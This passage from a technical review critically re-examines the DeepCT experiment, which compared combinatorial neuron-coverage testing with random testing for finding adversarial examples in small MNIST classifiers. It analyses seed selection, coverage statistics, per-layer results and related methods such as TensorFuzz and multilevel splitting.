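DeepCT was never run on the other 950 seeds, and Ma and colleagues do not report the adversarial ratio for the ten million random tests on each network. That ratio could be tiny or substantial. In an extreme case, if half of the random tests at the 194 fragile seeds had been adversarial, the ratio over all 1,000 seeds would be 9.7%, about the same as DeepCT's on the difficult seeds. Running both methods on the same 50 seeds, drawn from the full 1,000, would have shown which found more adversarial examples.

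Later accounts of the study tend to omit the selection. Ben Braiek and Khomh write that random testing was ineffective even with a large number of tests, and do not mention the 266 seeds at which it worked. In their own paper, Ma and colleagues call random testing easy to use, scalable and "worth a first shot" before deeper analysis. They also cite Sun and colleagues' view that random testing is ineffective, although the results of their own first stage partly contradict it.

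### What 50 out of 50 implies

Despite the selection, the results show that passing 10,000 random tests around an image gave almost no assurance that these networks were locally robust there. DeepCT found a counterexample in all 50 cases checked on each network.

Because the 50 seeds are a random sample of the 734, the result can be used to estimate how DeepCT would perform on all of them. If DeepCT failed on more than about 6% of the 734, a sample of 50 would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With 95% confidence, DeepCT would therefore succeed on at least about 690 of the 734.

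This gives a rough measure of how much random testing misses, assuming that DeepCT's adversarial examples really lie within 0.15 of the seed. On the smaller network, at least 194 + 690 = 884 of the 1,000 seeds would have an adversarial example within the budget, and random testing found one for 194 of them, or 22%. The same calculation for the larger network gives 178 out of 868, or 21%. On that assumption, random testing with 10,000 tests per seed missed roughly four out of five vulnerable images.

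The same numbers limit what we can conclude from the experiment about DeepCT's merits. If nearly every image has an adversarial example within the budget, a perfect score on 50 images may not be hard for a method that searches with knowledge of the network. Ma and colleagues did not run a direct attack on the same seeds, so the experiment does not show whether DeepCT is better or worse than other informed searches.

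### Unequal information and unequal effort

The random tests used no information about the network, while DeepCT's solver uses the network's weights. The two methods therefore differ in both the coverage criterion and the test generator.

Tests can be generated by random noise or by the solver, and either can be used with or without a coverage criterion. Ma and colleagues tested random noise without the criterion and the solver with it. If a tester used the criterion only to choose among their 10,000 random tests, keeping those that produced new activation configurations, the chosen tests would include no adversarial examples, because there were none among the 10,000. Ma and colleagues did not try the solver without the criterion, aimed at randomly chosen pairs of neurons whether or not earlier tests had covered them. That test would show how much the coverage criterion adds.

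Sun and colleagues, whose generator DeepCT borrows, used the same kind of linear programs on ten small MNIST networks, but with different coverage criteria. One criterion requires a test to switch a single neuron in one layer, without switching any others in that layer, and thereby switch a neuron in the next. The adversarial ratio for this criterion ranged from 5.8% to 18.9% and averaged 9.8% over the ten networks, almost exactly DeepCT's figure. Across all four criteria, the ratios ranged from 2.4% to 21.1%.

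The close match may be a coincidence, because Sun and colleagues did not remove fragile seeds and plotted the distances of their adversarial examples instead of applying a fixed limit of 0.15. Still, the same solver produced adversarial ratios of around 10% under a criterion that does not involve combinations of neurons within a layer, so DeepCT's ratio is weak evidence for the value of those combinations.

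The two methods also differ in computing time. Neither version of the DeepCT study gives running times, but Sun and colleagues report 0.5 to 0.9 seconds per solver call. At that speed, 8,032 tests would take roughly one to two hours per seed, and 13,351 would take roughly two to three hours. Calls that produce no test would add to these times.

A random test requires running the network only once. Even if each test takes a full millisecond, 10,000 tests take ten seconds, and 3.6 million take an hour. With equal computing time, random testing would therefore have had at least 360 times as many attempts. It might still have failed at many of the 50 seeds, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

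### Repeated runs and tests outside the budget

Random testing draws its noise at random, and DeepCT picks its next target at random, but Ma and colleagues mention no repeated runs in either the preprint or the 2019 version. Both versions give only one set of averages per network, without showing how results vary among the 50 seeds. An average of 800 adversarial examples per seed could mean several hundred at nearly every seed, or thousands at a few and a handful at the rest.

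This matters little for the number of seeds, because a difference of 50 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance in the random draws. It matters more for the adversarial ratio, because a few seeds near the decision boundary could supply much of the total.

A more serious problem is that the solver can return tests more than 0.15 from the seed, and Ma and colleagues do not say in either version whether they counted the misclassified ones as adversarial examples. They do state that none of the 50 seeds is locally robust at 0.15, so presumably at least one misclassified test per seed was within that distance. The adversarial ratio is less certain. If half of the 800 adversarial examples they counted per seed were more than 0.15 away, valid ones would make up about 5% of all tests.

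A smaller uncertainty is how the random tests handled pixel values below the permitted range. Most of an MNIST image is black background with a pixel value of 0, so any negative change there falls below the range. Testers usually reset such values to 0, which cancels about half of the changes to the background. Ma and colleagues do not say whether they did this, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide, and the choice could change the number of fragile seeds.

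### Triplets of neurons across two layers

Sekhon and her co-author Cody Fleming also tested a criterion based on combinations of neurons, but their experiment compares it with random inputs only on coverage. They applied their criterion, which covers triplets of two neurons from one layer and one from the next, to three convolutional MNIST classifiers, LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, and averaged the results:

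| Test suite | Triplet coverage | Coverage of single neurons | Share of tests counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 random inputs | 8.9% | 30.5% | not reported |
| 550 guided inputs | 31% | 98.5% | 87.8% (483 of 550) |

Sekhon and Fleming use the first row to show that their criterion is demanding. Ten random inputs switch on about 30% of the neurons but cover only 8.9% of the triplet criterion. The comparison is fair because both percentages describe the same ten inputs.

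The rise from 8.9% to 31%, however, does not show that guided tests cover more than random ones, because the guided suite is 55 times as large and adding a test can never lower coverage. Suppose a pair of neurons takes its rarest combination on 1% of ordinary inputs. Ten random inputs have a 9.6% chance of including that combination, while 550 have a 99.6% chance. A larger random suite could therefore also have raised coverage substantially. A fair comparison would have needed a random suite of 550 inputs, which Sekhon and Fleming did not test.

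Sekhon and Fleming also compare their 87.8% with DeepCT's adversarial ratio of less than 10% and conclude that their method performs better than existing ones, but the two percentages measure different kinds of failure. In DeepCT, a failure is a small change to an image that alters the class one network assigns to it. Sekhon and Fleming count a failure when several networks trained for the same task disagree about an image. They change the image's brightness in their tests and do not mention a perturbation budget.

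Sekhon and Fleming acknowledge that disagreement between the networks is an unreliable oracle. If all the networks make the same mistake, the test passes, and they also observed correct behaviour being counted as a failure. In a footnote, they say they started from all inputs, including any on which the networks already disagreed before the brightness changed. The test generator may therefore not have caused some of the 483 failures.

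The only goal of DeepCT's solver is to reach a combination of neuron states. Sekhon and Fleming's gradient search had a second objective, to make the networks disagree, so a high failure rate would be expected. They did not run the search with the disagreement objective alone, which would have shown whether the triplets contributed anything.

### The lack of replications

No one seems to have published a replication of the DeepCT comparison, or a later test of neuron combinations against random testing that gives both methods the same seeds and computing time. Guo and colleagues included "combinatorial testing" among the search terms for their survey, which covers work up to April 2025. Their table of criteria for feedforward networks, the kind DeepCT tests, lists the t-way neuron criteria only under DeepCT.

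Researchers have re-examined other coverage criteria instead. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicates and extends an earlier study of neuron coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) compares six kinds of criteria, including single-neuron coverage and the criteria of Sun and colleagues, but not t-way combinations. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews NLC, a criterion based on how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and correlate.

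So far, opinions of DeepCT have been based on the original experiment. Marijan and Gotlieb say the approach "can be promising" if researchers overcome its limitations.

A replication would not need much equipment. Both networks have fewer than 80,000 parameters, MNIST is freely available, and Sun and colleagues have released their testing tool, DeepCover. For the smaller network, the solver takes one to two hours per seed on a laptop, so running it on 50 unfiltered seeds would take 50 to 100 hours.

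## Why can ten thousand random tests find nothing?

Random noise changes each pixel independently, so most of its effects on the network's output cancel out. An adversarial example needs many small changes that push the output in the same direction. Adversarial examples can lie very close to the original image but make up so little of the space within the perturbation budget that 10,000 random draws include none.

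### What zero failures in 10,000 tests rules out

Let p be the share of inputs within the budget that are adversarial. Then n uniform draws hit at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 0.0003, all 10,000 tests would miss with probability 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.0003. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a million tests would lower it to about 0.000003.

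Finding nothing in 10,000 random tests limits the volume that adversarial examples occupy, but it does not show that there are none. In 784 dimensions, a region can span most of the range of every pixel and still take up a tiny share of the volume. The allowed inputs around an MNIST digit form a 784-dimensional cube in which each pixel can vary over a range of 0.3. A smaller cube that spans 98% of each pixel's range takes up 0.98^784 of the volume, or about 0.00000013. If every input in that smaller cube were adversarial, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1 in 760 chance of finding any of them.

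The 95% figure also assumes that the tester picks the seed input before seeing the results. Ma and colleagues picked the 50 seeds for their comparison from images that had passed random testing, so some may have passed by luck. If 100 of the original 1,000 seeds had p = 0.0003 on one of the networks, about five of them would have passed all 10,000 tests there.

In the 2018 preprint, Ma and colleagues conclude that random testing provides no confidence in local robustness when it finds nothing. They are right, because local robustness requires p to be exactly zero. But the tests do provide confidence in a weaker property, which is sometimes the one a tester needs: random noise of this size rarely changes the predicted class.

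### Why noise stays far from the worst case

A simplified network shows how p can be so small when adversarial examples are close by. An image changes class when the score of the correct class loses its lead over the closest rival. Let m be this lead at the seed input, and assume that it changes linearly with the pixels. If a test adds δ₁ to the first pixel, δ₂ to the second and so on, the lead becomes

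m + w·δ = m + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w₇₈₄δ₇₈₄

Each weight w gives the effect of one pixel on the lead. The test is an adversarial example if the total is below zero.

Random testing draws each pixel's δ independently and uniformly between −e and e, where e is the perturbation budget. Each draw has a variance of e²/3, and the variances of independent terms add. The sum w·δ therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of e‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An attacker who knows the weights can do much better by moving every pixel by the full e in the direction that reduces the lead. The lead then falls by e‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

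The worst case is √3‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations away from the average random test. If only one pixel affected the lead, this would be 1.7 standard deviations, and random noise would often come close to the worst case. If the 784 weights follow a normal distribution, the distance is about √3 × √(2/π) × √784, or 39 standard deviations.

A sum of 784 independent terms closely follows a normal distribution, so the chance of a hit depends on how many standard deviations of noise it takes to use up the lead. With a budget of 0.15, the results are:

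| Lead, as a share of the largest possible drop | Smallest change to every pixel that flips the class | Lead in standard deviations of noise | Share of random tests that are adversarial (p) | Chance that 10,000 tests find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0075 | 1.9 | 0.027 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.015 | 3.9 | 0.00005 | 42% |
| 12% | 0.018 | 4.6 | 0.000002 | 1.7% |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 5.8 | 0.000000003 | 0.003% |
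| 20% | 0.03 | 7.7 | less than 10^−14 | less than 1 in 10 billion |

None of these images is locally robust. In the last row, an attacker needs only a fifth of the budget, yet random testing has practically no chance of success. Random testing shifts abruptly from almost always succeeding at 5% to almost always failing at 12%, so it identifies only images with extremely close adversarial examples and misses many others that are far from robust.

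More tests help only a little. With 10,000 tests, random testing has an even chance of success when the lead is about 10% of the largest possible drop. With 3.6 million tests, which take an hour at one millisecond each, it has an even chance when the lead is about 13%. So giving random testing as much computing time as DeepCT's solver would probably have helped less than a 360-fold increase in tests suggests.

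Larger images make the problem worse. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and with normally distributed weights the largest possible drop is about 540 standard deviations. A lead of 1% of that drop would give p ≈ 0.00000004. Arcuri and Briand found that in ordinary software, random testing catches up with combinatorial testing as the number of factors grows, but their result concerns faults that depend on a small, fixed number of factors. The failure here depends on a small contribution from nearly every pixel, and adding pixels makes random changes less likely to act in the same direction.

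Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If the decision boundary is not too curved near an image, random noise must be roughly √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the class, where n is the number of inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the noise must be about 28 times as large. The gap between random and worst-case noise therefore does not depend on the network being exactly linear.

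### How much the simplified network leaves out

A ReLU network is exactly linear only while no neuron switches on or off. When neurons switch, the weights w change, and the worst-case perturbation may help the attacker more or less than the formula predicts. The network also has nine rival classes for each digit instead of one. If all nine were equally close, p could be up to nine times as large, which would matter in the second row of the table but hardly at all in the last two.

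The assumption about the weights matters more. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black, and a network may give them little influence. If only 196 of the 784 pixels mattered, the worst case would be about 19 standard deviations away instead of 39, and the p of 0.00005 would apply to a lead of 20% instead of 10%. Random testing would then reach twice as far into the budget but still miss most of it.

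The table also doesn't account for negative pixel values being reset to zero. If every pixel were black, pixels could only get brighter. This would halve the attacker's worst case and reduce the standard deviation of the noise by 44%, so the worst case would still be about 35 standard deviations from the seed's score. The noise would also brighten the image on average, which could raise or lower the lead, but typically by less than one standard deviation.

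The normal distribution slightly overstates the smallest probabilities because uniform noise is bounded. For the 15% row, the correction is about a fifth, which does not change the conclusion.

Ma and colleagues do not report the leads or pixel weights of their seeds, so we can't place them in the table. A tester could calculate both for each seed with one run of the network and one gradient computation. If the simplified account is right, the seeds where random testing succeeded should have leads below about 12% of the largest possible drop, or below a somewhat higher limit if few pixels matter.

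### What the noise did inside DeepCT's networks

DeepCT's coverage measurements show that random noise changed very little inside the networks. Over all hidden layers, Ma and colleagues report these averages for 10,000 random tests per seed:

| Measure for pairs of neurons | 64-32-64 network | 84-42-64-42-84 network |
|---|---|---|
| Dense coverage | 34.95% | 32.56% |
| (0.5, 2)-completeness | 33.75% | 26.98% |
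| (0.75, 2)-completeness | 3.75% | 2.10% |
| Sparse coverage | 2.28% | 1.18% |

A single test achieves 25% dense coverage. The other 9,999 tests added about ten percentage points on the smaller network and less than eight on the larger one. If the 64 neurons of a layer behaved like independent coin flips, 48 tests would almost certainly cover all four configurations of every pair.

The (0.5, 2)-completeness figures mean that 66.25% of the pairs on the smaller network and 73.02% on the larger kept the same configuration through all 10,000 tests, so neither neuron in those pairs ever switched.

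This lets us estimate how many neurons switched. If a share f of the neurons in each layer switched at least once in the 10,000 tests, then neither neuron switched in about (1 − f)² of the pairs. Setting this equal to 0.6625 for the smaller network gives f ≈ 0.19, or about 30 of its 160 hidden neurons. Setting it equal to 0.7302 for the larger network gives f ≈ 0.15, or about 46 of its 316.

The other coverage figures are consistent with this estimate. A pair can take three or four configurations only if both of its neurons switch, which should happen in about f² of the pairs, or 3.5% on the smaller network and 2.1% on the larger. The reported (0.75, 2)-completeness is 3.75% and 2.10%, respectively. The estimate assumes that switching neurons are spread evenly over the layers. With the most uneven distributions that fit the (0.5, 2)-completeness, the share of neurons that switch on the smaller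 network could be from 17% to 32%. All these figures are averages over 50 seeds, and the seeds may differ considerably.

In the first hidden layer, each neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the pixels, like the lead in the simplified network. The largest of 10,000 random deviations in such a sum is typically about four standard deviations, while the worst case may be 39. Few neurons switch because noise affects only those whose sums were already close to zero.

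Different images increase coverage much more than noisy copies of one image do. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 random MNIST test images switch on nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier at least once. DeepCT used different networks and measures, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that DeepCT's low figures come more from keeping every test close to one seed than from choosing inputs at random.

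Ma and colleagues suggest that random testing missed the adversarial examples because it did not systematically explore the network's states. The coverage figures fit this explanation, but they also fit one in which coverage plays no part. If no neuron can switch within the perturbation budget, the network's lead is exactly linear there, and every test suite has a dense coverage of 25%. An attacker can still change the predicted class by choosing pixel changes that all reduce the lead. Random changes almost never change the class because they mostly cancel out. This cancellation may therefore explain both the low coverage and the failure to find adversarial examples, without one causing the other.

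DeepCT's solver avoids this cancellation. To switch a neuron while keeping the largest pixel change as small as possible, it has to change many pixels together in the direction that affects the neuron. Its tests are therefore more likely than noise to change the class scores substantially, even though the solver does not target a different class.

### Where the claim of ineffectiveness comes from

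Ma and colleagues call random testing ineffective based on a small experiment in the March 2018 version of the paper by Sun and colleagues. For each of ten MNIST networks, Sun and colleagues took one image and generated 100,000 random images within 0.1 of it. They found adversarial examples for only one of the ten networks.

Ten images are too few to estimate how often random testing works. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% at the 95% confidence level. That range includes the 18 to 19% success rate that Ma and colleagues found for random testing on 1,000 seeds. If that were the true rate, a sample of ten would contain at most one success about 40% of the time.

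Random testing also had a smaller budget, which ten times as many tests could not offset. In the simplified network, reducing the budget from 0.15 to 0.1 shrinks the noise by a third, so the same lead equals 1.5 times as many standard deviations. An image with p = 0.0003 at the larger budget would have p ≈ 0.00000013 at the smaller one. At 0.15, 10,000 tests would find an adversarial example 95% of the time, but at 0.1, even 100,000 tests would find one only about 1% of the time. Sun and colleagues did not apply the 0.1 limit when they counted the adversarial examples from their own method, so the experiment does not compare the two methods on equal terms.

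They treated the result as provisional and expected that a more carefully designed method based on running tests, combined with techniques that use the network's weights, could improve testing. In a later version, they called random test generation "prohibitively inefficient" for neural networks and cited another paper for this claim.

Odena and Goodfellow provide a different kind of evidence. Their tool, TensorFuzz, uses coverage-guided fuzzing, a technique that has found many serious bugs in ordinary software. It keeps a collection of inputs, called the corpus, and repeats these steps:

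1. Choose an input from the corpus, with a preference for recent additions.
2. Change it at random. For images, the tool adds white noise, and the user can limit the largest difference from the original image.
3. Run the network and record the outputs of selected neurons.
4. Find the closest earlier record. If the distance exceeds a threshold, add the new input to the corpus.
5. Save the input as a test case if it causes the kind of failure that the user is looking for.

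TensorFuzz replaces the table of neuron combinations with a single distance. Odena and Goodfellow found that recording only the class scores from the final layer, or only the layer before it, often gave good results. TensorFuzz does not need ReLU neurons or a linear program, so it can test many more types of network than DeepCT's solver can.

According to Ben Braiek and Khomh's summary, TensorFuzz did better than random search at finding three things: inputs that cause a numerical error, where the program returns "not a number" (NaN) instead of a result; inputs on which a network with 32-bit numbers and a copy with 16-bit numbers disagree; and undesirable behaviour in language models that process text one character at a time.

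None of these problems involves finding an adversarial example around a correctly classified image. To test for numerical errors, Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately faulty loss function. The classifier reached 98% validation accuracy, and no image in the dataset triggered a numerical error. TensorFuzz found such errors quickly, including when they repeated the experiment with different initial weights. This shows that a search can find rare failures that ordinary test data misses, but it is little evidence of how random noise compares with neuron combinations in tests of local robustness.

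The comparison still helps separate the effect of coverage from that of the test generator. TensorFuzz changes inputs at random, without using the network's weights. If the random search used the same kinds of changes, TensorFuzz's advantage must come from keeping unusual inputs and changing them again, which can move an input much further than a single change. DeepCT's random tests all start from the original seed, so a test that nearly changed the predicted class has no influence on the next one.

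### What random testing is good for

Random testing quickly identifies the most fragile seed inputs. At one millisecond per test, 10,000 tests on each of 1,000 seeds take less than three hours, and a tester can save time by stopping at the first adversarial example for each seed. In the simplified network, random testing finds the seeds for which a change of about 0.015 to every pixel is enough to alter the class, although the tests change pixels by up to 0.15.

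The number of hits provides more information than a pass or fail. If 27 of 10,000 random tests are adversarial, the hit rate is 0.0027, which in the simplified network corresponds to a lead of 2.8 standard deviations, or about 7% of the largest possible drop. The tester can then estimate, without searching for the right direction, that changing every pixel by about 0.011 in that direction would flip the class.

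For normally distributed noise, there is a similar result that does not assume linearity. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel causes an error with probability p, where p is less than one half. However the decision boundary curves, there must then be an error within a Euclidean distance of

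σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With p = 0.0027, the nearest error is at most 2.8σ away, while a typical noisy version of an MNIST image is 28σ away. A tester who finds even a few errors at random therefore knows that much closer ones exist. The inequality gives no such bound when p is zero, and 10,000 tests without a hit cannot distinguish zero from a very small number.

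Random testing also directly estimates the probability of failure under noise. If a camera's sensor adds random noise and nobody is trying to deceive the network, the operator mainly needs to know how often that noise changes the predicted class. An adversarial example that noise would produce once in a billion images may not matter. The test noise must resemble the real noise, however, and independent uniform changes of up to 0.15 per pixel are a poor model of blur, shadows or a dirty lens.

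When failures are common, counting them is enough to estimate the failure rate. If 50 out of 10,000 tests fail, the estimate is 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Rare failures need many more tests, because a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. At p = 3 × 10^−9, as in the 15% row of the table, that would take about 31 billion tests, or roughly a year at one millisecond each.

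*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2019) uses multilevel splitting to estimate such small probabilities. The method reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It starts with random inputs and measures how close each is to being misclassified by subtracting the correct class's score from the highest score among the other classes. It then keeps the closest inputs, for example the top tenth, and replaces the rest with copies of them. Next, it moves all the inputs at random, rejecting any move that would take an input below the cutoff for being kept. The moves follow the original noise distribution, so the result still measures the chance of failure under that noise.

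The method repeats these steps until enough inputs are misclassified, then multiplies the fractions from all the rounds. If each round keeps a tenth of the inputs, a failure with a probability of 3 × 10^−9 takes eight full rounds and part of a ninth. With 8,000 inputs and 100 moves per input in each round, this takes about seven million network runs, or two hours at one millisecond each. In the ideal case, where the moves make the inputs independent of one another, the relative standard error would be about 10%. Simple random testing would need a year to achieve the same error.

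Multilevel splitting is not strictly random testing, because it uses earlier results to choose later tests. It needs the network's class scores but not its weights. If the inputs that come closest to failing in the early rounds all lie near one part of the decision boundary, the method may never reach a larger group of failures elsewhere, and its estimate will then be too low. Running it several times with different random inputs can reveal large differences between the estimates, but even runs that agree may have missed some failures.

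## Is it enough to cover the early layers?

In the DeepCT experiment, covering the first hidden layer was enough to find at least one adversarial example for each of the 50 seeds on both networks, but not to find most of the adversarial examples. On the smaller network, tests aimed at the first layer made up half of the suite but produced only about 1.5% of its adversarial examples.

The purpose of the test determines which of these results matters. A single adversarial example is enough to show that the network is not locally robust at a seed, but retraining the network on adversarial examples requires many.

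### The claim in the two versions of the study

In the 2018 preprint, Ma and colleagues conclude that covering the first several layers of their two networks already detects "sufficient adversarial examples". They do not define "sufficient", and they leave open whether the result holds for other datasets and networks.

The main evidence offered for this claim is the state of the test suite after three layers have been covered. The smaller network has only three hidden layers, so for that network the claim means that covering every layer is enough. Only the larger network, with five hidden layers, had later layers that could be skipped.

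The 2019 version no longer contains this conclusion, and its wording is more cautious elsewhere. Ma and colleagues wrote in the preprint that DeepCT might already have detected "most" of the adversarial examples after three layers, but changed this to "many" in 2019. Both versions report the same measurements, and both note that layers may contribute differently and that some may need more intensive testing. The 2019 version is only five pages long and leaves out all the preprint's highlighted conclusions, so Ma and colleagues may have cut this one to save space.

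### What each layer added

Ma and colleagues report running totals after each layer, averaged over the 50 seeds. The coverage figures refer to pairs of neurons in all hidden layers of the network:

| Network | After hidden layer | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Tests so far | Adversarial ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-32-64 | 1 | 60.27% | 81.56% | 4,073 | 0.29% |
| 64-32-64 | 2 | 76.94% | 91.98% | 6,768 | 2.17% |
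| 64-32-64 | 3 | 93.62% | 98.23% | 8,032 | 9.91% |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 1 | 46.96% | 75.10% | 8,547 | 1.87% |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 2 | 68.91% | 87.52% | 11,573 | 3.53% |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 3 | 97.15% | 99.05% | 13,129 | 8.84% |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 4 | 97.41% | 99.11% | 13,217 | 9.35% |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 5 | 97.81% | 99.21% | 13,351 | 9.98% |

Running totals hide how productive each layer was. Multiplying the tests so far by the adversarial ratio gives the number of adversarial examples so far, and subtracting the previous row leaves what the layer added. On the smaller network, for example, DeepCT had found about 12 adversarial examples per seed after the first layer and 147 after the second, so the second layer added 135. The same subtraction for dense coverage gives the number of new activation configurations:

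| Network | Hidden layer | New tests | New adversarial examples | Share of new tests that are adversarial | New activation configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-32-64 | 1 | 4,073 | 12 | 0.3% | 14,770 |
| 64-32-64 | 2 | 2,695 | 135 | 5% | 1,890 |
| 64-32-64 | 3 | 1,264 | 649 | 51% | 1,130 |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 1 | 8,547 | 160 | 1.9% | 32,170 |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 2 | 3,026 | 249 | 8% | 5,320 |
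| 84-42-64-42-84 | 3 | 1,556 | 752 | 48% | 4,940 |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 4 | 88 | 75 | 85% | 26 |
| 84-42-64-42-84 | 5 | 134 | 97 | 72% | 43 |

On the smaller network, one in 345 first-layer tests was adversarial, compared with about one in two third-layer tests. The third layer accounted for 16% of the tests and 82% of the adversarial examples. On the larger network, the first two layers accounted for 87% of the tests but 31% of the adversarial examples.

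A tester who needs only one adversarial example per seed could have stopped after the first layer and skipped about half of the tests on the smaller network and a third on the larger. The first layer alone succeeded on all 50 seeds, so the estimate of at least about 690 successes among the 734 seeds in the pool also applies to testing only that layer. But starting with the third layer would be much faster if its tests still succeed as often when run first, since a tester would typically need only about two tests to find an adversarial example.

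The calculation assumes that Ma and colleagues pooled the tests from all seeds to get the adversarial ratios. They may have calculated a ratio for each seed and averaged the 50 ratios, which can give a different result. Suppose one seed has 400 adversarial examples in 4,000 tests and another has 240 in 12,000. The average of the two ratios is 6%, but the pooled ratio is 4%. An error of this kind could not explain the contrast between 0.3% and 51%. The figures for the fourth and fifth layers of the larger network are less reliable, since they come from only 88 and 134 tests per seed.

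### Adversarial examples without new coverage

The last two layers of the larger network have the highest success rates, but covering their neuron combinations cannot be the main reason. The 222 tests for these layers covered only about 69 new activation configurations. Each test that added coverage added at least one configuration, so at least 150 tests added none. About 172 of the 222 tests were adversarial, so roughly 100 or more adversarial examples came from tests that added no coverage.

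The same pattern appears to a lesser degree in the second layer of the smaller network, where 2,695 tests added about 1,890 configurations, so at least 30% of the tests covered nothing new.

Both versions of the study allow for tests that miss their target. One possible cause is that the solver's smallest change leaves a neuron's weighted sum at exactly zero, which still counts as off. In that case, the image has moved almost all the way to the target, and perhaps across a decision boundary, without adding any coverage.

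### The effect of testing the layers in order

Later layers differ from early ones in both their depth and the order in which DeepCT tests them. By the time DeepCT reaches a deep layer, the tests for earlier layers have already covered most of it.

After DeepCT had generated tests for the first three layers of the larger network, sparse coverage was 97.15%, so about 10,405 of the 10,710 pairs were complete. Those three layers contain only 6,363 pairs, so at least 4,042 of the 4,347 pairs in the last two layers (93%) were complete before DeepCT generated any tests for them. By the same reasoning, at least 48% of the pairs in the smaller network's third layer were complete before DeepCT reached it.

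The remaining targets were combinations that thousands of altered images had not produced. They probably require larger changes to the seed, which are more likely to alter the predicted class, whichever layer the target is in. The high success rates in deep layers could therefore come partly from testing those layers last. Ma and colleagues do not report how far the tests for each layer were from the seed. If they counted misclassified tests outside the perturbation budget, such tests would be most common among the hardest targets.

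However, the order of testing is unlikely to explain everything. DeepCT also tried the hardest first-layer targets before moving to the next layer, unless it ran out of time. On the smaller network, all the first-layer tests together, including those for the hardest targets, produced only about 12 adversarial examples per seed.

An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by covering each layer on its own, starting each time with an empty coverage table. The tester would use the same seeds and number of tests for every layer and count only adversarial examples within the budget. The smaller network would need three runs per seed. If third-layer tests still succeeded about half the time and first-layer tests at similar distances from the seed rarely did, depth would be the better explanation.

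### Results by layer from another criterion

The tests by Sun and colleagues target pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. On MNIST, most of the resulting adversarial examples came from targets in the middle layers.

This appears to conflict with the rising success rates in DeepCT, but the two results measure different things. Sun and colleagues plotted each layer's share of all the adversarial examples found. By that measure, the larger DeepCT network also peaks in the middle:

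| Hidden layer of the 84-42-64-42-84 network | Share of all tests | Share of all adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 12% |
| 2 | 23% | 19% |
| 3 | 12% | 56% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 6% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7% |

A layer's share of the adversarial examples found depends on how many tests target it and how often they succeed. In DeepCT, the last two layers had small shares because few of their targets were left. In the networks Sun and colleagues tested, the number of targets varies with the widths of adjacent layers. One network, with hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, has 4,180 neuron pairs between the first two hidden layers and 7,252 between the third and fourth, but only 750 between the last hidden layer and the ten outputs. Pairs in deeper layers were also often harder to cover, which would further reduce the number of successful tests there. A peak in the middle therefore does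 not show that a test aimed at a middle layer is the most likely to find an adversarial example.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects, used a different measure. For each layer, they averaged the distance between the adversarial examples and the original images. Targets in deeper layers led to smaller changes to the images. If the same were true of DeepCT, larger changes could not explain its high success rates in deep layers.

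However, the CIFAR-10 result may not carry over. The network has convolutional layers, and Sun and colleagues replaced the linear program with gradient search. They started the search with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the network's error. The search then moved the image closer to the original or farther away until it met the target. Since the starting direction already favoured misclassification, part of the result may come from the attack rather than the choice of layer.

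### Why depth might matter

Sun and colleagues point out that a change of class results directly from changes in the last hidden layer. The class scores are weighted sums of that layer's outputs, so the lead of the correct class over a rival can be written as

lead = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where each v is the output of a neuron in the last hidden layer, each a is its effect on the lead, and c is a constant. Suppose a neuron has an output of 2 and adds 1.5 to the lead for each unit of output. Switching it off takes 3 away from the lead. If the lead was below 3 and nothing else changed, the network would now assign the image to the rival class.

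Switching off a neuron in the first layer affects the class scores less directly. In the smaller DeepCT network, it raises some of the inputs to 32 second-layer neurons and lowers others. Those changes affect 64 more neurons, and many of the effects may cancel before they reach the class scores. This cancellation would explain why first-layer targets so rarely produced adversarial examples, but neither group of researchers tested for it.

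Turning a neuron on should matter less than turning one off. The solver makes the smallest possible change, so a neuron that was off ends up barely above zero and adds almost nothing to the lead. Any change of class must then come from the altered pixels' effect on other neurons. Comparing the success rates of the two kinds of targets in the last hidden layer would be a simple test of this explanation.

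Another possible explanation is that early layers respond to local details and deeper layers to larger structures. That is plausible for the convolutional network in the CIFAR-10 experiment, but less so for the fully connected DeepCT networks, where every first-layer neuron receives all 784 pixels.

If coverage targets yield more adversarial examples the closer they are to the output, the best target may be the output itself. A test generator could use the solver to find an image that scores higher for a wrong class than for the correct one. This would be an attack on the network that uses no coverage criterion.

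### Choosing neurons by their influence on the output

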